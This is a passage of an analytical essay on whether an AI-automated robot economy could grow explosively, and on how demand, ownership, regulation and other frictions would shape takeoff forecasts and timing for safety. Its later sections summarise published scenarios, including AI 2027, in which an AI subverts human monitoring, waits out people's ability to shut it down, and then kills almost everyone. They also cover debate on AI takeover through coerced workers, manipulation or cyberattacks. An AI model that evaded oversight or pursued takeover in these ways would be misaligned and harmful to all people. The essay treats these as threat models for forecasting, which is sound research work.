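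Erdil and Besiroglu see more room for demand to grow, arguing that in most countries, raising average living standards to those of the wealthiest residents would increase output by orders of magnitude. If people wanted 100 times today's output, growth could continue for almost seven doublings, or 11 years at Binder's pace. Sunlight might allow nine doublings of energy use, so demand could limit growth before energy does.

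#### Reasons to build without shoppers

In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, a sceptic asked who would be buying a car every other day. One reply is that factories can be customers for other factories. Another reader compared the situation to building automated factories on an alien planet, where the natives' wishes don't affect how fast the factories double. The comparison is correct about the machinery, but the sceptic had assumed that people stay in control, and people need a reason to keep building. Reinvestment lets them consume later, but it doesn't give them that reason.

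Rivalry between states could supply the demand. The same reader pointed out that there is no limit to how expensive an arms race can get. The sceptic thought this too special a case to describe how an economy normally runs, but Binder's essay suggests it might not be so unusual. Military power depends on industrial capacity, and if output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. A government might keep building for fear of falling behind, even if its citizens had everything they wanted.

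Rivalry would sustain growth only while there were serious rivals. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. Its government would then have less reason to keep doubling its arsenal.

#### Who owns the machines

Each reply assumes something different about ownership. Poor people's needs create demand only if they can pay, and machines that do all the work would take away most wages. Consumption therefore has room to grow tenfold only if ownership is widespread or governments redistribute the income, and neither is certain. In Forethought's *Will Automation Cause Runaway Inequality?*, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell discusses why fellow economist Thomas Piketty's prediction of runaway inequality, though probably wrong about the past, may be right about a future with full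 automation.

If a few people owned nearly everything, growth would depend on their plans. They might want vast private projects, or be content long before output reached ten times today's level. Rivalry between states could drive growth without consumer demand, but governments would have to own the machines, tax their owners or direct what they build. Binder warns that such governments would no longer depend on their citizens as taxpayers or soldiers, and so might feel free to ignore them.

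Ownership also affects how much of its output the economy reinvests. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* does not forecast a savings rate, because a military race would raise it, while attractive new consumer goods or fear of a catastrophe would lower it. The demand objection therefore leaves physical growth possible but uncertain, and the outcome depends more on politics and the distribution of wealth than on production technology.

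### Physical output and measured GDP

Binder's forecasts of physical output do not translate directly into gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces for final use. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, Trammell writes that "real GDP is not a quantity". Statisticians cannot add steel to haircuts, so they average the growth rates of different products, weighting each by its share of spending.

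Cost disease can hold down measured growth through those weights. Suppose people initially spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on services that only humans provide. Output of goods doubles every year, output of services stays the same, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5.

| Year | Output of goods | Goods' share of spending | Growth rate of real GDP | Real GDP |
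|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 35% a year | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 11% | 8% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 2% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 0.07% | 2.0 |

In ten years, output of goods grows 1,000-fold while real GDP only doubles. After the fifth year, an economist looking at GDP alone would see a sluggish economy, even though factories were still doubling every year.

The statistics in this example are accurate. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a different problem, whether official figures would miss explosive growth by, for instance, adding new products too late. They think this unlikely, partly because later revisions of American GDP have shown little systematic bias. They also cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014. Better statistics would not remove the effect of cost disease, because people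 really would be spending most of their money on things that had not become more plentiful.

GDP would diverge less from physical output if spending on machines stayed high, because new factories and government weapons both count towards GDP. If an arms race kept governments spending half of national income on machines, and output of machines doubled every year, real GDP would grow by at least 35% a year. The gap would be widest in a peaceful economy where people spent most of their money on one another's services.

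GDP is better for judging how much richer people feel, though the Foundation for American Innovation doubts that it would mean much in a world of abundance. The foundation argues that a planet made of diamond would add nothing to GDP if nobody valued it, and that access to one would make diamonds as cheap as sand. Physical output is a better guide to military power and pressure on the environment. An army with 1,000 times as many drones, for example, is more powerful however cheap the drones have become.

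### Would restraint last?

Binder accepts that regulation will slow deployment but thinks stopping it would be very hard. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring one. If the United States gave up the robots and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology. The temptation to defect would always remain, and Binder expects that some country would go ahead.

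Arithmetic supports him if the holdouts can grow alone. Suppose countries with 99% of world output ban robot factories and stand still, while the holdouts, with the other 1%, double their output every year. The holdouts catch up with everyone else in under seven years, or in just over three if they start with 10%. A ban that covers most of the world but not all of it would therefore cause a one-off delay.

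But small holdouts might not be able to grow alone if they depended on imported chips. The larger countries could withhold the chips, and would still have most of the world's industry and military power during the first few years. Binder's argument shows that restraint needs enforcement, but not that enforcement would fail.

#### What nuclear power shows

Nuclear power shows that rich countries can leave a working technology underused for decades. A reactor first generated electricity in December 1951, according to Palladium's *How America Lost the Atomic Age* (2023). Yet nuclear power supplies only 19% of American electricity and 10% of the world's, according to *Nuclear Power* (2026), a paper from the free-market think tank AIER. A lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare recording from autumn 2025 says that American utilities ordered the last of their early reactors in the 1970s. They have built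 only two more since, both extremely expensive.

Analysts disagree about how much of this is due to regulation. Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* blames excessive rules for high American costs. The New Atlantis' *A Nuclear Renaissance?* attributes the decline to unfavourable economics and poor regulation, and to a lesser extent public fear. AIER adds that the industry owed its existence to government support, including a 1957 law that capped payouts for accidents. If reactors were never very profitable without help, their decline is weaker evidence about whether regulators could hold back a profitable technology.

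The incentives to build reactors were also much weaker. The Breakthrough Institute credits centralised state ownership for the standardised reactors of France, South Korea and China. But electricity is only one input among many, and coal and gas could supply it too, so countries that built fewer reactors did not fall hopelessly behind in the way that a country giving up yearly doublings would.

Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI regulation to nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. The comparison is discouraging for anyone who wants a lasting limit on world growth, because a single large holdout could defeat such a limit, whereas arms control can be worthwhile even if a few countries build bombs.

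#### How rules leak

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could delay explosive growth but is unlikely to block it. They cite Britain, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway from the 1780s to the 1840s, and the government eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that valuable technology leaks across borders, but weaker evidence about whether countries would limit their own use of it, because Britain was trying to keep the machines for itself. Erdil and Besiroglu also acknowledge that few precedents exist for regulating a technology that could raise output tenfold.

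Their main practical argument is that limits on AI development would become harder to enforce. Training a leading system now takes so much computing power that governments could find and restrict it. But in the estimates they cite, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. At that pace, a system that today needs 1,000 times the legal limit would fall within it in 7.5 to 13 years.

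Limits on robot factories might hold longer than limits on AI, because a steelworks or a large power station would remain visible from orbit, while better software can make an AI system small enough to hide. A government that could no longer control who had advanced AI might still control how much heavy industry the AI ran. On domestic law, the Foundation for American Innovation argues that present institutions could not support such rapid growth without massive violations of property rights.

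Political decisions can quickly change what kind of limit a rule imposes. Canada and the United States are both trying to shorten permit times, which would shrink a recurring lag. Accidents can have the opposite effect. Japan shut down all its reactors for years after the Fukushima disaster in 2011. Binder mentions that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release. A worldwide quota on robot factories would be a ceiling for as long as every major country enforced it. If it collapsed after 30 years, it would have been a 30-year delay, and growth might then be faster than it would have been at the start, because engineers would have had that time to improve the machines.

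## What the sorting changes in takeoff forecasts and safety timing

Two forecasters who agree that frictions will hold back a robot economy can still make very different predictions. How much the predictions differ depends on the kind of friction each forecaster expects and the date they are forecasting.

The table shows an economy that becomes fully automated at the start of 2035 and would then double every year. The only physical limit it includes is the ceiling in the last row.

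| Friction | Year output reaches 4 times its 2035 level | Output in 2045 | Output in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2037 | 1,024-fold | about 33,000-fold |
| Three-year delay | 2040 | 128-fold | about 4,100-fold |
| Every doubling takes twice as long | 2039 | 32-fold | about 180-fold |
| Each doubling takes 20% longer than the last | 2037 | about 65-fold | about 190-fold |
| Ceiling at 50-fold | 2037 | 50-fold | 50-fold |

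In 2045, the four slowed economies are within a factor of four of one another in size. By 2050, the delayed economy is about 80 times as large as the capped one. A forecast of roughly 50-fold growth by 2045 could therefore be right even if the forecaster assumed the wrong friction, but the same assumption would then make the forecast for 2050 badly wrong.

People can also impose a delay on purpose. Semafor reported in 2026 that the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wanted the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier AI research. The group sets out its recommended plan in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the two governments postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, from 2030 to 2040.

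A pause delays all later events equally only if everything else stops too. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of Plan A, quotes Davidson's worry that computing capacity would keep growing during a pause. If the agreement then collapsed, AI could improve much faster than it would have without a pause. The plan limits growth in the production of robots and computing to fourfold a year, which still allows 64-fold growth in three years. The reviewer doubts that speed is the main cause of risk and expects researchers to use the extra years to learn how to make AI safe.

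### Frictions in published scenarios

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, the AI race continues. The United States and China create special economic zones in 2028, waive red tape there and let AI plan production. By the end of that year, factories in the zones make a million robots a month. The zones' economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the human economy makes it grow even faster.

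Permits hardly matter in this ending, and the initial delay is very short. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes to *AI 2027*, companies convert existing factories about five times as fast as in the Second World War because superintelligent systems direct the work. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, whereas Denain and Rivière's surge scenario takes three years to reach a plausible 5 to 10 million humanoids a year. The timing in *AI 2027* therefore depends heavily on the fivefold speed-up, which Kokotajlo and Lifland call a reasonable but very uncertain guess.

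They also expect AI to find new mines and better ways to process ore before existing supplies run short. But space does run short. By early 2030, robots and factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and the AI expands into areas where people live, killing almost everyone because they are in the way. A ceiling could therefore be dangerous in itself if an AI that had escaped human control could raise it by taking land from people.

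The one-year doubling time in *AI 2027* rests partly on comparing a factory's weight with the weight of what it makes in a year. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons. But the factory buys steel, glass and many finished parts, and the comparison leaves out the equipment that makes them. Binder's estimate, also about a year, is stronger evidence because it covers the whole supply chain.

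In *AI 2040*, the main limits on growth are deliberate. American output growth rises to just over 80% a year in 2033 and stays there through 2039, so output grows about 60-fold in seven years. A quota on robots keeps growth from accelerating further, and is so strict that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. The plan delays only superintelligence, and factories keep multiplying in the meantime. The reviewer expects weaker restrictions but slower growth, of 30–60% a year, which would multiply output 6- to 27-fold over the same period.

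Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a mathematical model that links computing power to AI development, automation and economic growth, and lets users choose the assumptions. Investment in the model responds to economic conditions. Its adjustment costs resemble a recurring lag because they make it more expensive to expand quickly than slowly.

| Forecast | Growth of the robot economy | Main frictions |
|---|---|---|
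| *AI 2027* | Doubles in about a year without outside trade, then accelerates | A brief factory conversion, then a shortage of space |
| *AI 2040* | Output grows just over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039 | A quota on robots and computing |
| *GATE* | Depends on the user's assumptions | Adjustment costs, limited investment and incomplete automation |
| Forethought | Doubles in about a year at first, then accelerates | Factory costs and construction times, with an energy ceiling much later |

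Forethought's note sets resource limits aside when it estimates how fast growth would accelerate, and acknowledges that human bottlenecks might keep growth below its technical maximum. Like *AI 2027*, it treats the need for human workers as temporary. Forecasts change greatly if that need lasts. In the January 2026 draft of their weak-links paper, Jones and Tonetti found that accelerating growth would raise output in 2040 by only 4%.

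### How much changes while people decide

Even if a constant factor leaves the final outcome unchanged, it gives people more time to react. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024, almost 3.3 years later. The table shows how much a robot economy would grow over that period and two shorter ones.

| Period | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years | Doubling every five years |
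|---|---|---|---|
| A one-year safety test | 2-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.1-fold |
| A two-year lead over a rival | 4-fold | 2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| From the AI Act's proposal to its entry into force | 9.7-fold | 3.1-fold | 1.6-fold |

If industry doubled every year, legislators would have written the law for an industry a tenth the size of the one it eventually governed. The wait would actually be longer, since the AI Act's requirements apply in stages after its entry into force. But growth might be slower in the early years. In Binder's transition model, electricity output takes about four years to double for the first time, so a law proposed at the start could enter into force before then, though robot production would have grown much more by that date.

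Slower doublings also shrink the advantage a country gets from starting first, but only if its lead in years stays the same because it depends on something else, such as when each country develops advanced AI. If the same friction slowed both countries and the race to develop AI, a two-year lead would stretch to four years as the doubling time went from one year to two, and the leader would still have four times its rival's output.

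Frictions that affect only one country can let a country that starts later overtake it. Suppose two countries have equal industries. One starts expanding two years earlier, but slow permits limit it to doubling every two years, while the other doubles every year. The second catches up four years after the first began, and two years later it is twice as large. Forethought's podcast episode on AI and the physical world raises a similar possibility, that an authoritarian country could lose the race to develop AI but still build up its industry first.

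The same episode discusses why having twice a rival's GDP might amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. The figure may come from the fact that an economy growing by 2.3% a year takes 30 years to double. But past doublings of GDP came with better technology. A country that doubled its output by copying existing factories would have twice as many weapons, but not necessarily more advanced ones.

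### Would slow factories buy time for safety?

Slow factory growth might protect people for as long as AI needed them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debate when that need will end. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI that could keep increasing its population if all humans died. It would have to run its power plants, repair its machines, mine quartz and turn it into chips. She thinks AI would probably need to be self-sufficient to cause human extinction, because otherwise killing the people who maintained its equipment would destroy the AI too.

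Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He expects that even after engineers had a robot with all the physical abilities of a person, it would take another 10 to 20 years to build 100 million or more cheap, repairable ones. He cites a company whose sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier. It has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

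If AI minds arrived long before there were enough robot bodies, developers could have years to find and correct failures. A large human workforce could also refuse to cooperate. Even in *AI 2027*, the AI avoids an open coup at the end of 2027 because people could probably still shut it down, and waits until 2030 to kill them.

The opposing view is that people could lose control well before robots replaced them. Forethought expects rapid progress in software first, partly because developers can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as they have trained it, whereas making millions of robots takes years. AI algorithms also double in efficiency every year or less, while Forethought guesses that robot technology takes one to four years to do so. In *AI 2027*, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of controlling their future, and the robot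 build-out starts only afterwards.

Slower factories might help little in that scenario. The killings come in mid-2030, about two and a half years after the build-out begins. If every step of the build-out took twice as long, they would come around the end of 2032. That delay would be valuable if people discovered the deception and could still act. However, AI has already subverted their monitoring systems by 2028 and advises most senior officials, so the extra years might change nothing.

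Human labour also gives people less power than it appears. Lee thinks AI could in theory run a whole society by directing workers through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could do everything people can. He hopes people would not put up with it. He believes this would take tens of millions of workers, because mines, cables and forests are spread over the world. Cotra thinks a few thousand might eventually be enough. She says coerced workers or willing defectors would then become important in AI takeover scenarios.

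Much therefore depends on whether software can keep improving quickly without many more chips. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes bottlenecks to AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as factory construction times. If both were severe, AI would transform the world gradually over decades. *AI 2027* assumes the bottlenecks to AI progress are weaker, because better researchers use computing power more efficiently, and algorithmic progress accounts for about half of AI scaling since 2020.

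Even so, a shortage of computing power greatly slows software progress in the scenario. In September 2027, 300,000 copies of an AI system better than any human researcher work at about 50 times human speed, but algorithmic progress is only about 50 times as fast as normal because they lack the computing power to run enough experiments. Slow chip production could therefore help limit software progress, but slow robot or steel production would have much less effect until AI developers needed more chips and power stations than the existing economy could supply.

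Slow factories probably offer significant protection against AI that plans to replace people physically, but much less against cyberattacks, manipulation or a political takeover. Cotra also thinks superintelligent AI could bypass the factories by directing laboratory work on tiny self-copying machines. She and Lee disagree about how quickly AI could discover such technology.

### What observers could measure

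Successive doubling times are the most direct evidence of the shape of growth. If they stay the same, any friction is probably a constant factor or a recurring lag. If they lengthen, a growing drag or a ceiling is more likely. Denain and Rivière find that robot production now doubles about every three years on average, but people still run the industry.

Early doubling times could mislead observers. In the transition model from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, electricity's second doubling takes about half as long as its first, even though technology stays fixed. Someone who extended that pattern would predict continuing acceleration just as growth was about to settle at a constant rate. Steady doublings also don't rule out a nearby ceiling, as the logistic curve showed.

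A better sign of dependence on people is how much human work each unit of output requires. Cotra would like researchers to map everything that sustains today's AI systems, including how automated the chipmaker TSMC and the power stations are, and count how many people the systems could lose without being affected. She guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people. Going from 20 million to 1,000 for an AI population of the same size would take about 14 halvings, or one about every eight months to finish within ten years. If the number stopped falling at a few million, the remaining people would probably be doing tasks that machines could not take over.

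Lee would watch humanoid robots in particular, including their cost and how easily people can repair them. He expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, so if robotics advanced rapidly with few humanoids, that would suggest to him that people were still essential. Cotra would count any automation that took over more of the work. Both would watch whether robots get better at handling objects.

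Lead times include time spent in queues as well as production, so they need careful interpretation. If waits rise during the first surge in demand and then fall, the shortage mainly caused a one-off delay. If construction itself keeps taking a year, that lag recurs in each round of growth. If waits lengthen with every doubling even after suppliers have expanded, something is getting harder as the economy grows.

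The energy and machine time needed to produce a tonne of a resource can help distinguish a growing drag from a constant factor. For copper, they would be more informative than the dollar price, which also depends on demand and on changes in other prices. If the energy and machine time per tonne rose with every doubling, poorer ores would be slowing growth more and more. If copper became expensive but cables cost about the same because manufacturers had switched to aluminium, the shortage would no longer matter much.

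Permit prices could also show when policy was the main friction. The $200,000 permit in *AI 2040* costs several times as much as the $30,000 robot in Binder's central case. A permit price that high would mean companies wanted far more robots than the quota allowed. If the price fell to nearly zero while growth remained slow, something other than the quota would be limiting growth.

### Possible does not mean likely

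These measurements would improve forecasts once automation was well under way, but people have to make decisions before then. The forum member who reposted Moorhouse's interview pointed out that Binder's work gives little idea of how likely an industrial explosion is. That member puts the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at about one in ten million. Someone can accept Binder's arithmetic and still hold such a low estimate, because the arithmetic does not cover when full automation will arrive or whether AI would turn against people.

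Proponents have made similar concessions. Coefficient Giving's summary of Davidson's 2021 report says the arguments make explosive growth plausible but do not prove it. Erdil and Besiroglu think high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted because the prediction extends growth models far beyond the conditions in which economists have seen them work. Binder's input-output method avoids some of those models' assumptions about technology, but it also describes an economy that has never existed.

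To estimate how likely a growth rate is, a forecaster needs more than evidence that it is possible. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that machines can do all industrial work by 2045, a 60% chance that physical and technical limits would then allow yearly doublings, and a 50% chance that governments and owners would let those doublings happen if they were possible. The overall probability is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15%. Binder's calculations mainly affect the second estimate. Even if they raised it from 60% to 90%, the overall probability would rise only to about 23%.

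A forecast's probability also depends on how it defines success. A forecaster who required only a doubling every five years could give a much higher probability, because many constant-factor slowdowns would no longer prevent success. A longer deadline would similarly make one-off delays matter less. Neither change would raise the probability much if people remained essential to production and their number could not grow.

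The estimate of when full automation will arrive is probably the least settled. Coefficient Giving's summary cites an earlier draft report by Cotra that gave an 80% chance of human-level AI by 2100. She now thinks self-sufficient AI, a more demanding milestone, will probably exist within ten years. Lee, who has considered the same robots and factories, expects it to take about five times as long.
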